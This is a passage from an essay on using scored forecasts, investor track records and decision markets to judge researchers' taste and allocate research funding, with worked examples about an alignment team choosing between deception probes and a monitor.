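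For a record of a few dozen predictions, the Brier score is the safer choice. A lead who scores long shots separately could use the log score for those and tell everyone in advance to stay between 1% and 99%. Anyone comparing scores with published ones should check the scale. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so always saying 50% earns 0.5.

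### Three parts of a Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to divide a Brier score into three parts. First, sort the predictions into groups that share the same stated probability. Then:

*Brier score* = *f*(1 − *f*) − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *f*)² + (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*q*ₖ − *f*ₖ)²

Here *N* is the number of predictions, and *f* is the fraction of predicted events that happened. Group *k* contains the *n*ₖ predictions with a stated probability of *q*ₖ, and *f*ₖ is the fraction of the events in that group that happened.

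The first term, uncertainty, is the score from assigning every event the overall frequency *f* as its probability. It is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. The second term measures discrimination, and it is larger when the groups differ more in how often their events happened. The third measures calibration error.

In an invented example, a researcher forecast ten events, and five of them happened. The researcher gave five events a 90% chance, and four of those happened. The researcher gave the other five a 30% chance, and one happened. A cautious colleague split the events into the same two groups but gave them 55% and 45%, and another colleague gave every event 50%.

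| | Researcher | Cautious colleague | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Discrimination (subtract) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Calibration error (add) | 0.01 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| **Brier score** | **0.17** | **0.2225** | **0.25** |

If the pattern continued, the lead could correct the cautious colleague's calibration by reading 55% as 80% and 45% as 20%, which would lower the score to 0.16. The lead can't correct the colleague's discrimination, which is the part that bears on taste.

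Ten questions are too few to measure discrimination. Someone who assigned the 90% and 30% forecasts at random to ten coin flips would still get a discrimination term of 0.025 on average. The problem is worse if every prediction has a different probability. Each group then contains one event, which either happened or didn't, so the formula gives anyone the maximum discrimination. The lead should sort the predictions into two or three wide groups, even though this makes the formula only approximate.

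Data from forecasting tournaments also suggest that discrimination matters more than calibration. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) analysed 515 people who forecast political and economic events. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves. Discrimination in one half had a correlation of 0.57 with accuracy in the other, compared with 0.36 for calibration. Most forecasters were fairly well calibrated, and the best ones stood out mainly by discriminating better.

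### How many predictions it takes

The simplest test of taste is to count how often a researcher picks the better of two ideas. Suppose the lead wants no more than a 5% risk of crediting someone who is guessing, and an 80% chance of recognising someone who is right 60% of the time. The number of independent questions needed is:

((1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 153

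The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. At ten finished comparisons a year, this takes about fifteen years.

| How often the researcher picks the better idea | Questions needed | Years at ten a year |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 62 |
| 60% | 153 | 15 |
| 70% | 37 | 4 |

This standard may be stricter than the lead needs, because the lead has to fund somebody. If one researcher is right 60% of the time, another is guessing, and each answers 20 questions, the better one will score higher about 68% of the time and lower about 21% of the time. A short record therefore deserves some weight in a close decision, even though it proves little.

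Forecasts given as probabilities carry more information than forecasts that only pick an outcome. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls counting right and wrong answers an extremely inefficient way to compare forecasters. But luck still matters a great deal when forecasters give probabilities. In Aldous's simulations of 100 questions, a forecaster whose typical error was five percentage points smaller than a rival's got the better score only about 75% of the time.

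MacKay gives a simple rule for comparing two people who answered the same questions. If their forecasts typically differ by *d*, luck moves the gap between their average Brier scores by a standard deviation of at most *d*/√*N*. A gap twice that size is good evidence of a real difference. If the researcher's forecasts about the probes typically differ from a particular colleague's by 0.2, the standard deviation is:

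0.2 / √15 ≈ 0.052

The researcher would need to lead that colleague by about 0.10. A lead of 0.05 could easily be luck and would have to last for about 64 questions to be convincing.

MacKay applied the same reasoning to the department's 2010 World Cup prediction tournament, which MacKay had won by 0.002 over 64 matches. Good evidence of skill would have required a margin of about 0.02. The runner-up, the head of department, had copied the bookmakers' odds.

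### The best record out of many

The lead may also pick out the best of everyone's records, which makes luck much harder to rule out. If 50 people guess on 20 yes-or-no questions, each has a 5.8% chance of getting 14 or more right. On average, about three of them will do so, and any of their records would look impressive on its own. There is a 95% chance that at least one person will score that high.

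The lead would do better to give the top few scorers a new set of questions and ignore their old scores, since guessers will go back to getting about half right. Demanding a much higher score on the first set would reject nearly everyone with real but modest skill. To keep the risk that any of the 50 guessers passes below 5%, the lead would have to require 18 right answers out of 20, and someone who really is right 60% of the time would reach 18 less than 1% of the time.

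Even a long forecasting tournament can be won by someone who isn't the most accurate forecaster. Aldous simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors ranging evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The most accurate contestants never won, and the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate. The best contestants all gave nearly the true probabilities, so their scores were nearly the same. The less accurate contestants' forecasts were more scattered, and there were so many of these contestants that a few happened to err in the direction of what occurred.

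When even the best contestants had typical errors of 15 points, they won more often than the others, but less often than one might expect. Research forecasts are probably at least that inaccurate, so the extreme result may not apply. Aldous also assumed that people's errors were independent, but colleagues who have read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes.

### Getting more evidence from each project

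The lead needs fewer comparisons if they record how much better or worse the chosen idea did. Suppose again that a researcher picks the better of two ideas 60% of the time. If these margins follow a bell curve, about 97 comparisons are enough instead of 153. The margins have to be on a common scale, which is easy for several tests of probes but hard for projects in different fields.

Having everyone answer the same questions helps even more. Suppose two accurate forecasters each answer 100 questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 5% to 95%. If they answer different questions, one has to lead by about 0.056 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, because either may have had easier questions. If they answer the same questions and their forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, a lead of 0.02 is enough.

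The lead can also collect many small predictions from each project, but these often succeed or fail together. If the language model happens to represent deception in a way that probes pick up easily, most of the predictions about probes will come true for that one reason. With *m* predictions about each project, and a correlation of *ρ* between the luck in any two of them, the equivalent number of independent predictions is:

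*total number* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Suppose a researcher makes 15 predictions about each of ten projects, and *ρ* is 0.3. The 150 predictions carry about as much information as 150 / 5.2, or about 29, independent ones. More questions about the same ten projects could never raise this above 10 / 0.3, or about 33. After the first few questions per project, the lead gains much more by adding projects than by adding questions.

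### Shrinking scores towards the average

An unusually good score usually owes something to luck, so the best estimate of a person's skill lies between their own score and the group's average:

*estimate* = *group average* + *r* × (*own score* − *group average*)

The weight *r* is *n* / (*n* + *k*), where *n* is the number of independent questions and *k* is the variance due to luck on one question divided by the variance in true skill across the group. Suppose luck moves a person's score on one question by about 0.15 relative to the group, and true skill varies by about 0.02. Then *k* is (0.15 / 0.02)², or about 56. For the researcher with fifteen predictions, *r* is 15 / 71, or 0.21, and the estimate is:

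0.20 + 0.21 × (0.15 − 0.20) ≈ 0.19

The lead should therefore expect the researcher to beat the average by about 0.01 next time, not by 0.05. Even 0.01 is too high if the fifteen predictions depended on each other.

Shrinking can also change who ranks first. Someone who scores 0.12 on ten questions gets an estimate of 0.188, while someone who scores 0.17 on 150 questions gets a better estimate of 0.178. A group of five researchers has too little data to estimate *k* well, so the lead has to make a rough guess. A high guess is safer because it limits how much anyone gains or loses from a few lucky or unlucky results.

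### Whether forecasting skill lasts

The best evidence that some people really are better forecasters comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections, wars and changes in oil prices. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, picked the top 2% of its forecasters each year and called them superforecasters.

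Mellers and colleagues studied 743 of the project's participants, who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years, and found their skill "surprisingly consistent over time". Atanasov and Himmelstein studied 515 forecasters from the same project who worked alone. The forecasters' accuracy on a random half of their questions correlated at 0.74 with their accuracy on the other half, and each half averaged about 21 questions.

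That is a strong result for so few questions, but 21 predictions may not be enough to separate the members of a research group by skill. The volunteers probably varied much more in ability and effort than colleagues who have all passed the same job interviews. People could also update their forecasts for months as news came in, so part of the skill was diligence. The correlation was 0.83 for people's last forecasts on each question but 0.68 for their first forecasts, which are more like the judgment a researcher makes when choosing a project.

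Skill was also less stable from one year to the next. Atanasov and Himmelstein report correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between people's ranks in successive seasons. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives 0.65 for all the project's forecasters. Different samples and measures may explain the difference. A correlation between two equally long records is an estimate of *r* in the shrinkage formula, so on the lower figures a lead should expect only about 40% of a forecaster's advantage to carry over to the next season. Research groups settle far fewer questions a year than these tournaments did, so their leads should expect less to carry over.

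About 70% of superforecasters kept their status the following year, according to AI Impacts. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that, for two years running, they did not fall back towards the average as a group. A fall would be expected if luck had played a large part in their selection. But the project had put them in elite teams, and working in a team made other forecasters more accurate. The superforecasters' later success therefore reflects better working conditions as well as lasting skill.

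Surveys seem to reveal lasting skill at least as well as markets. Ranks based on market earnings had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.18 between seasons, lower than ranks based on surveys. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), which used data from the same competition, found the two methods equally good at spotting talent.

For a lead without a long record to score, the obvious early signs of skill are poor guides to accuracy. Among 404 of the forecasters, people's ratings of their own expertise had no correlation with accuracy. Scores on reasoning tests correlated better, at 0.27 among 409. The best sign available before any outcomes were known was how close people's first forecasts were to the group's combined forecast. This closeness had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy on other questions, but like reciprocal scoring, it counts against anyone who sees something the group has missed.

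*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy across a wide range of events. Two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so a lead who hired only from the top quarter would have rejected a third of them. A Good Judgment Project participant wrote in the newsletter post *the forecasting proficiency test* that an earlier version was better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best.

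### From one field to another

Skill carries over between fields to some extent. Atanasov and Himmelstein quote figures from Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, whose scores inside and outside their specialties had a correlation of 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Luck on both sets of questions makes these correlations lower than the true ones, but they suggest that discrimination is partly specific to a field. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people who forecast one social science experiment well tend to forecast others well. Their finding is closer to research, but it covers a single branch of science.

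In the existential risk tournament, superforecasters roughly matched the specialists on questions further from geopolitics, about AI, climate technology and weapons. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. General forecasting skill therefore helped about as much as specialist knowledge, at least on average.

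The average does not show that the superforecasters' lower expectations of progress made them less accurate than the specialists about AI but more accurate about climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. A general habit of expecting little change would explain the results in both fields.

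A researcher could build a good record with the same habit, by doubting every new idea in years when most fail. The lead can check for this by looking at whether, among the ideas the researcher rated highly, the successes got higher probabilities than the failures, and at how the researcher scored on the few ideas that worked. Someone whose only skill is doubt will have given those few the same low probabilities as the rest.

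## What investors' records show about lasting judgment

Fund managers are the best-documented case of people trusted for their results rather than their explanations. Their clients can look up years of returns, but few could follow the reasoning behind each purchase. If good results were a reliable sign of good judgment, the link should be easy to see in investing.

### Mutual funds

A mutual fund pools savers' money and invests it, usually in shares. *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (Carhart, 1997) covers 1,892 US share funds from 1962 to 1993, including the roughly one-third that had closed by the end. Each January, Carhart sorted the funds into tenths by their return over the past year and tracked them for another year.

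The previous year's top tenth of funds beat the bottom tenth by about 8 percentage points a year. Most of that gap had explanations other than skill. The kinds of shares the funds held explained 4.6 points. Shares that have risen over the past year tend to keep rising for a while, and the best funds happened to own more of them. Funds that seemed to seek out such shares did no better. Fees and trading costs explained another 1.7 points, and most of the rest came from the worst funds, which kept doing badly. More than 80% of the top tenth dropped out of it each year, compared with the 90% expected if the rankings were random.

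Even this limited persistence seems to have disappeared. In *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?*, Choi and Zhao reproduced Carhart's result for the original period but found no significant persistence from 1994 to 2018.

Researchers can benefit from the same kind of accident. If probes generally work well this year, anyone enthusiastic about probes will score well, even if they can't tell a good probe project from a bad one. The lead should therefore compare forecasts with the base rate for the same research area, much as Carhart compared funds' returns with the returns on the kinds of shares they held.

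In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) asked how good the best records would look if no fund manager had any skill. They took 3,156 funds from 1984 to 2006 and subtracted from each fund's returns its average advantage over a comparable mix of passive investments. They then drew months at random to create 10,000 artificial histories in which funds could do well only by luck.

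After fees, the real funds did worse than the artificial ones at almost every rank, and only about the top 2% matched them. Before fees, the best real funds did better than luck would explain, and the worst did worse. Fama and French estimate that true skill before fees has a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year, so fewer than one fund in six beats the passive mix by more than that.

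Skill this small is hard to see in one fund's record. The average fund had about nine years of returns, and the typical error in measuring its advantage was still about 3.4 points a year. The weight a record deserves, when shrinking it towards the average, is:

1.25² / (1.25² + 3.4²) ≈ 0.12

A fund that seems to have beaten the passive mix by 5 points a year before fees can therefore be expected to beat it by only about 0.6 points a year in future. The average fund charged about 1.3 points, so clients paying that fee would still earn less than they would from the passive mix.

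These estimates may be too pessimistic. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, show that Fama and French's method can miss skill even when some funds have a large advantage. They also show that an earlier method, which gave more favourable results, too often finds skill where there is none.

The latest figures come from S&P Dow Jones Indices, which licenses stock indices and so has an interest in showing that active managers do poorly. Its *U.S. Persistence Scorecard* (Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, May 2026) followed the 505 US share funds that were in the top quarter for 2021. None of them stayed there every year through 2025, though about two would have by chance alone. This is a harsh test, since even a fund with a 50% chance of reaching the top quarter each year would stay there for four more years only 6% of the time.

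The results also depend heavily on which years are examined. Of the 521 funds in the top quarter for 2023, 33% stayed there in both 2024 and 2025, compared with the 6% expected by chance. Someone who saw only those three years could conclude that skill lasts.

Ganti and colleagues also ranked funds over two separate five-year periods, 2016 to 2020 and 2021 to 2025. The table shows what happened in the second period to the best and worst funds of the first.

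| Outcome in the second period | Top quarter in the first period | Bottom quarter in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 12% | 12% |
| Second quarter | 17% | 17% |
| Third quarter | 9% | 16% |
| Bottom quarter | 31% | 5% |
| Merged or closed | 10% | 23% |
| Changed investment style | 22% | 27% |

The best funds were more likely to fall to the bottom than to stay at the top. Luck alone would not produce such a strong reversal, so the kinds of shares that did well in the first period probably did badly in the second.

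### Private equity and venture capital

Private equity firms raise money from pension funds and other large investors for funds that usually last ten years or more. Buyout funds buy established companies, and venture capital funds invest in start-ups. A firm that does well raises a new fund every few years, so its track record is a series of funds.

*Private Equity Performance* (Kaplan and Schoar, 2005) studied 746 funds, most of which started before 1995. Firms that beat the industry with one fund tended to beat it with the next and the one after that. *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, 2020) gives the correlation between one fund's return and the next fund's as nearly 0.5. But about half of the funds in Kaplan and Schoar's database had not reported their returns, and later work found flaws in the data.

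Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues (2023), in *Has persistence persisted in private equity?*, used better data, taken from investors' own accounts, on 2,337 US funds that started between 1984 and 2015. They measured each fund by its final return, or by its latest return if it was still running. Venture capital firms' results still persisted strongly from one fund to the next. Among buyout firms, a top fund's success predicted the next fund's results less well after 2000 than before.

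Investors don't have those final returns when they decide whether to back a firm's next fund. A firm usually raises that fund while its current one is only partly finished, so the current fund's value still depends on estimates for companies it hasn't sold. Harris and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the returns that investors could see at the time. For buyout funds raised after 2000, the previous fund's ranking no longer significantly predicted the next one's performance. Venture capital funds still showed persistence, though it was weaker after 2000 than before.

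Funds' early returns were only moderately correlated with their final returns, and firms tended to avoid raising money when their current fund looked weak. Researchers could time their requests in a similar way, asking for another year of funding just after a good early result. The lead can prevent this by setting the decision date in advance. To learn whether past records would have helped with earlier decisions, the lead should count only the predictions that the judge had settled by the time of each decision.

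Korteweg and Sorensen (2015), in *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, tried to separate lasting differences between firms from luck. A firm's successive funds overlap in time, so the same good years can raise the returns of both and make luck look like skill. After correcting for this overlap, they estimated that expected returns still differed by 7 to 8 percentage points a year between firms in the top and bottom quarters.

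That difference is very large, but investors can hardly use it because individual funds' results are so noisy. According to Buyouts' *Are GPs skillful, or just lucky?*, which reports on an earlier version of the study with 1,924 funds, investors would need to see 25 to 50 past funds to identify a skilled venture capital firm. A firm that raises one fund every three years would take 75 years to raise 25.

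Some investors seem to choose firms better than others. *Measuring Institutional Investors’ Skill at Making Private Equity Investments* (2019) estimates that an institution whose skill is one standard deviation higher earns one to two percentage points more a year.

### Skill that doesn't show in the returns

Managers may be skilled even if their high returns don't persist. Berk and Green's *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004) showed how skilled managers could end up with ordinary returns. Clients move their money to managers who have done well, but a large fund is harder to invest profitably than a small one, partly because its own purchases push prices up. Clients keep adding money until the manager's advantage is gone.

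Suppose one manager can beat the market by 4 percentage points before costs, another can beat it by 2, and costs take 1 point for every $100 million in the fund. With $100 million each, the funds would beat the market by 3 points and 1 point after costs. But more clients join until the first fund reaches $400 million and the second $200 million. Both funds then only match the market, so the better manager's skill shows in the size of the fund rather than in its returns.

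Berk and Green fitted their model to data on how clients move money and which funds survive, and it implied that 80% of managers had enough skill to earn back their fees. The model also predicts that clients break even after costs, but Fama and French found that mutual funds as a group lost them about 1% a year. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, also found errors in how the model handles changes in a fund's size that come from its own returns. The model may therefore describe real funds badly, but it still shows that managers with different levels of skill can produce the same returns for clients.

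Private equity may be different because money can't move as easily. The published version of *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance* points out that firms raise funds several years apart and that nobody knows a fund's return until the fund ends. Kaplan and Schoar found that the best firms' funds grew proportionally less than weaker firms' funds, which would help the best firms keep their advantage.

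In a research group, success rates can hide differences in skill in the same way. Suppose a researcher with excellent taste runs three projects a year and 60% succeed. The lead is impressed and gives her nine a year, which leaves her less time for each, and her success rate falls to 40%. A colleague with three projects a year also succeeds 40% of the time. Their rates are now equal, but she averages 3.6 successes a year to his 1.2.

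### Success that lasts without better judgment

Early success can also bring advantages that make later success more likely. Nanda and colleagues studied this in venture capital with data on 46,013 investments made between 1961 and 2008, according to IESE Business School (2019). They counted how many start-ups went on to an initial public offering (IPO), which is a company's first sale of shares to the public and a common sign that a venture investment has succeeded.

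Nanda and colleagues report that each additional IPO among a firm's first ten investments predicted an IPO rate up to 8% higher on its later investments. An 8% increase would raise a rate of 20% to 21.6%. The effect faded over time.

The early successes came largely from investing in the right places and industries at the right times, and firms that had done this once were no better at doing it again. After their early successes, these firms invested at later stages and alongside larger groups of investors. Nanda and colleagues conclude that early success probably gave them access to better deals, which kept their results above average.

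This evidence is indirect, since nobody gave firms early successes at random. But it offers another explanation for the gap that Korteweg and Sorensen found. Their method can show that some firms' expected returns are higher, but not whether the lasting advantage comes from judgment or from access to deals.

Something similar probably happens in research. A researcher whose first project succeeds attracts stronger students and better collaborators, and gets more computing power. Suppose two researchers have equally good taste and would normally succeed in 30% of their projects. One gets lucky early, and the extra help raises their success rate to 45%. Over the next ten projects each, the lucky researcher will have more successes about two times in three. Those successes would look like fresh evidence of better taste, but the difference would be mostly due to the extra help.

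### Predicting projects that other people run

Scoring predictions removes part of this advantage even when researchers predict the results of their own projects. Colleagues know about the stronger students and the computing power, so they can raise their forecasts too. The researcher can predict better than they do only by knowing something they don't, or by influencing the result.

Predictions about projects that the researcher doesn't control remove more of the advantage of extra computing power. Suppose the two researchers forecast the same 30 projects at other laboratories. One researcher's extra computing power doesn't make those projects more likely to succeed, so it can't improve their score in the way it improves their own results. If the two have equally good taste, their expected scores should be about the same.

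Success may still improve researchers' forecasts without improving their taste, because well-known researchers see drafts early and hear which projects are in trouble. Their public support could also help another group recruit people or raise money. The lead can reduce these advantages by giving everyone the same briefing, keeping the forecasts sealed, and leaving out projects that any forecaster advises or reviews.

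Predictions about other people's projects also test only part of research taste, because they show whether a researcher can recognise a good idea but not whether they can come up with one. A researcher may also know far more about probes than about other laboratories' work. The lead should therefore keep separate scores for the researcher's own projects and for outside ones. If the researcher beats colleagues only on their own projects, they may have real but narrow knowledge, or they may be steering the results, and the scores alone won't show which.

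## Using predictions to decide which research gets funded

Researchers have little reason to deceive the lead about other people's projects when their forecasts only go into a track record, but they have much more reason once the forecasts decide who gets funded.

### Hanson's plan to pay for answers

In a 1990 paper, Hanson proposed that research funders choose which questions to fund rather than which people. A funder would put money into a betting market on a question, and anyone who found the answer before other traders would earn back the cost of the research by betting on it.

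He illustrates this with an invented story. A foundation wants to know the mass of the electron neutrino, a very light particle, and spends millions of dollars subsidising markets on it. Traders give a 5% chance that the mass is above a certain threshold. A laboratory estimates that two researchers could find out in three years for about $300,000, so it runs the experiment and keeps the result secret. By the time the experiment ends, the market price is 4%, but the result implies a chance of at most 0.1%. The laboratory bets against a high mass, publishes, and spends a few months persuading others that the experiment was sound. When the price has fallen to 0.7%, it starts selling its bets and makes $400,000.

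The subsidy would pay for an automated market maker like those in the replication markets, which rewards surprising results far more than expected ones. Suppose it uses the same logarithmic rule and the laboratory trades with nobody else. If the mass is low, moving the price from 4% to 0.1% earns:

*b* × ln(0.999 / 0.96) ≈ 0.04*b*

To pay the laboratory $400,000, the foundation would have to set *b* at about $10 million. If the opening price of 5% was about right, the foundation should expect to pay traders up to $2 million in total. If the mass turned out to be high, the foundation would pay about $30 million, mostly to whoever discovered that it was high.

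Each question would need an author to word it and an organisation that agreed to judge it. The judges' fee would come out of the money in the market, which might not be enough. If a market holds $10 and the judges can take at most 10%, there is only $1 for a judge who charges $5. Hanson would gamble the $10 for a one-in-five chance of $50. If the gamble succeeds, 10% of the $50 pays the judge, and if it fails, the bets are worthless and nobody needs a verdict. To keep judges careful, he would make them hold bets that a later, independent group will uphold their verdict.

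The plan would appeal to researchers who have good taste but can't explain it, because it doesn't require a proposal. But the laboratory needs $300,000 before it earns anything, plus money to bet with. It also has to persuade other traders that its result is right, or wait for the judges to rule. In *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?* (1995), Hanson quotes Arthur Diamond's complaint that it wasn't clear how a donor would distribute money through such a market.

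The writer Scott Alexander has proposed a version that pays for experiments more directly. As Hanson's blog post *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets* describes it, a tax of roughly 10% on winnings would fund tests of the theory people were betting on, so a market that paid out $1 million would raise about $100,000.

### Choosing between two projects

A lead who has to choose between projects could use a decision market, which Hanson proposed in 1999. Suppose the group can fund only one of two projects: the probes or a monitor, which is a second AI model that reads the answers and flags deception. The lead opens a market for each project on whether it will catch 90% of the deceptive answers if funded. The final prices are 60% for the probes and 80% for the monitor, so the lead funds the monitor. The lead settles the bets on the monitor once the result is known, but cancels the bets on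 the probes and returns the money, because nobody will find out how the probes would have done.

Because of these refunds, a trader may earn nothing by betting honestly. If she knows that the probes have a 70% chance and raises their price to 70%, the lead still funds the monitor and her bet is refunded. The same happens if she knows that the probes have a 90% chance but can only afford to push their price up to 75%.

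The first trader can expect to earn more by lying. After raising the price of the probes to 70%, she can bet against the monitor until its price falls to 69%. The lead then funds the probes and refunds the trader's bets against the monitor, so she loses nothing by lying and expects a profit on the probes. The group funds a project with a 70% chance of success instead of one with an 80% chance.

A trader can even profit by getting someone to choose a project she thinks is bad. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. One expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. If she says so, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing, because she hasn't improved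 the forecast for wind. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and she can expect a reward for predicting that solar would probably fail.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first worked out this problem in 2010, proving that if the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honest forecasting the best strategy for every trader in a decision market. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the problem affects even a neutral trader who has all the relevant information.

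A researcher who needs the funding has a simpler motive to lie. To get the probes funded, he only has to push the monitor's price below 60%, and if that works, the lead refunds his bets. Other traders can push the price back up, so he has to trade shortly before the markets close. The lead can make this harder by closing them at a time nobody knows in advance.

### Giving every project a chance

Chen and her co-authors had already found a way to restore honest incentives in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011). The decision maker has to give every option some chance of being picked, then divide traders' scores by that chance. Suppose the lead funds the project with the higher price 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. If the lead ends up funding the less likely project, its traders' gains and losses are multiplied by ten. What a trader expects from a forecast about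 that project is then:

0.1 × (10 × *gain*) = *gain*

For the project more likely to be run, the lead multiplies by 1/0.9 and the result is the same. Traders therefore expect to earn what they would if the group ran both projects, and they can't increase their expected earnings by changing which project is more likely to be run.

Suppose the lead pays $1,000 times the improvement in the Brier score. The table shows what the trader who knows about the probes can expect.

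| What the trader does | Lead always funds the higher price | Lead funds the lower price 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly raises the probes from 60% to 70% | $0 | $10 |
| Also lies by lowering the monitor from 80% to 69% | $10 | −$2.10 |

Chen and colleagues proved that random choice is unavoidable. If an option has no chance of being picked, nobody can check a forecast about it, so people can lie about it without penalty.

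One drawback of this scheme is that the scores depend much more on luck. The honest trader usually gets nothing, because the lead usually funds the monitor. She has a 7% chance of winning $700 and a 3% chance of losing $1,300. If the lead were certain to fund the probes, the trader would win $70 or lose $130. She expects $10 either way, but the variance is about ten times as large under the random scheme, so a lead who used the scores as a track record would need about ten times as many to measure the trader's skill equally well.

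Giving the unlikely project a 1% chance of being chosen instead of 10% makes this worse, because the lead then has to multiply its scores by 100. A market maker's maximum loss would rise from 69 tokens on an ordinary question to about 6,900. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to run this kind of market with shares that people buy and sell, and *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that moves the organiser's risk to somebody else. Neither method removes the extra effect of luck on the scores.

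The other drawback is that the group sometimes funds a project it thinks is worse. If two projects have a 70% and an 80% chance of success, funding the worse one one time in ten lowers the average chance of success by one percentage point. If the chances are 20% and 80%, it lowers the average by six points. But the group also finds out how some of the projects it would have rejected turn out. Without random choices, it might never discover that its forecasters keep underrating a certain kind of idea.

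The lead also has to go through with the unpopular choice. In Chen and colleagues' example, a manager has to be willing to hire the slower of two developers, and they call this "simply not credible behavior". It would help if someone else ran the draw in public. The promise is also easier to keep for a two-week pilot than for a year's work.

Even then, the scheme works only if traders don't care which project wins, as Chen and colleagues assume. With the payments in the table, a researcher who pushed the monitor from 80% to 59% would expect to lose about $44 but would raise the chance that the group funds his probes from 10% to 90%. The lead should therefore keep people from trading in markets that decide their own funding, even though they often know the most.

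If the lead trusts one adviser, random choice isn't needed. Chen and colleagues show that the lead can ask for a recommendation and tie the adviser's pay to how the chosen project turns out. An adviser who gets 1% of the project's value does best by recommending the project with the highest expected value. But the lead has to be able to measure the chosen project's value, which is rarely possible in alignment research. The lead also learns less about the alternatives. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proved in 2020 that when a decision depends on an expert's reports, payment can make the expert report honestly only on the expected value of the recommended option.

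### A decision market that chose replications

In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Felix Holzmeister and colleagues used a decision market to choose which published experiments to replicate. They started with 41 social science experiments published in the journal *PNAS* between 2015 and 2018, all run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In November 2021, 162 researchers, each with $50 to bet, traded for two weeks on whether each result would replicate.

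The traders knew that the team would replicate the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the other 17. Each of those 17 had a 2/17 chance of selection, so a winning share in either of the two drawn studies paid 8.5 tokens instead of one.

| Studies | Average price | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| 12 with the highest prices | 87% | 10 (83%) |
| 12 with the lowest prices | 30% | 4 (33%) |
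| 2 drawn at random | | 0 |

The prices were clearly informative and, on average, close to the actual replication rates. But with 12 studies in each group, the true rates could be anywhere from 52% to 98% for the high-priced studies and from 10% to 65% for the low-priced ones. The market's Brier score was 0.188, better than the score of about 0.248 from giving every study a 54% chance, the overall replication rate.

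As in several earlier projects, a survey of the same people did nearly as well as the market, scoring 0.202. The traders did not get their money until the team finished the last replication in October 2023, almost two years after the market closed.

The experiment doesn't show whether the random draws made people more honest, because it had no comparison market without them. The traders also had less at stake than people competing for a grant.

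The best selection rule depends on what the money is for. Holzmeister and colleagues replicated studies with high and low prices to test whether the market worked. They suggest that someone looking for false findings could replicate the studies with the lowest prices, while someone who wants to learn as much as possible could choose those with prices near 50%. A lead who always funds the project with the highest price will tend to favour safe projects over valuable ones.

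### Predicting how reviewers will grade departments

Governments also allocate research funding by grading whole departments. In the UK's Research Excellence Framework, experts review work that departments have already done. Universities complained that the 2014 round was expensive, and some had hired teams of science writers to prepare for it. *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations* (Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a market could provide similar information more cheaply.

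In a prediction market, 16 chemists with £30 each bet on the scores of 33 chemistry departments. Six of the eight departments that the market ranked highest finished in the top eight, and the market predicted Cambridge's winning score of 3.54 exactly. It also made large mistakes. For example, it ranked Liverpool around fifteenth with a predicted score of 2.85, but Liverpool came second with 3.50.

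Trading was very thin, with a median of four traders per department and none for two departments. The market's predictions correlated at 0.92 with the average answers to a survey of the same 16 people, so the betting added little to the ranking.

Thompson, Munafò and Penton-Voak's *A look at prediction markets* describes a plan by the University of Bristol and Jisc, a technology provider for UK universities, to develop a tool of this kind. A market couldn't completely replace the reviewers, because traders would be betting on the reviewers' grades. But a government could review a random sample of departments and use market prices for the rest, provided it scaled up the payouts for bets on the reviewed ones, as Holzmeister and colleagues did. Departments would then have a strong reason to manipulate their own prices.

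In the markets in SCORE and similar projects, participants predicted whether claims would replicate or what studies would find, so the results are not evidence that markets are a good way to choose grants.

### Objections to betting on science

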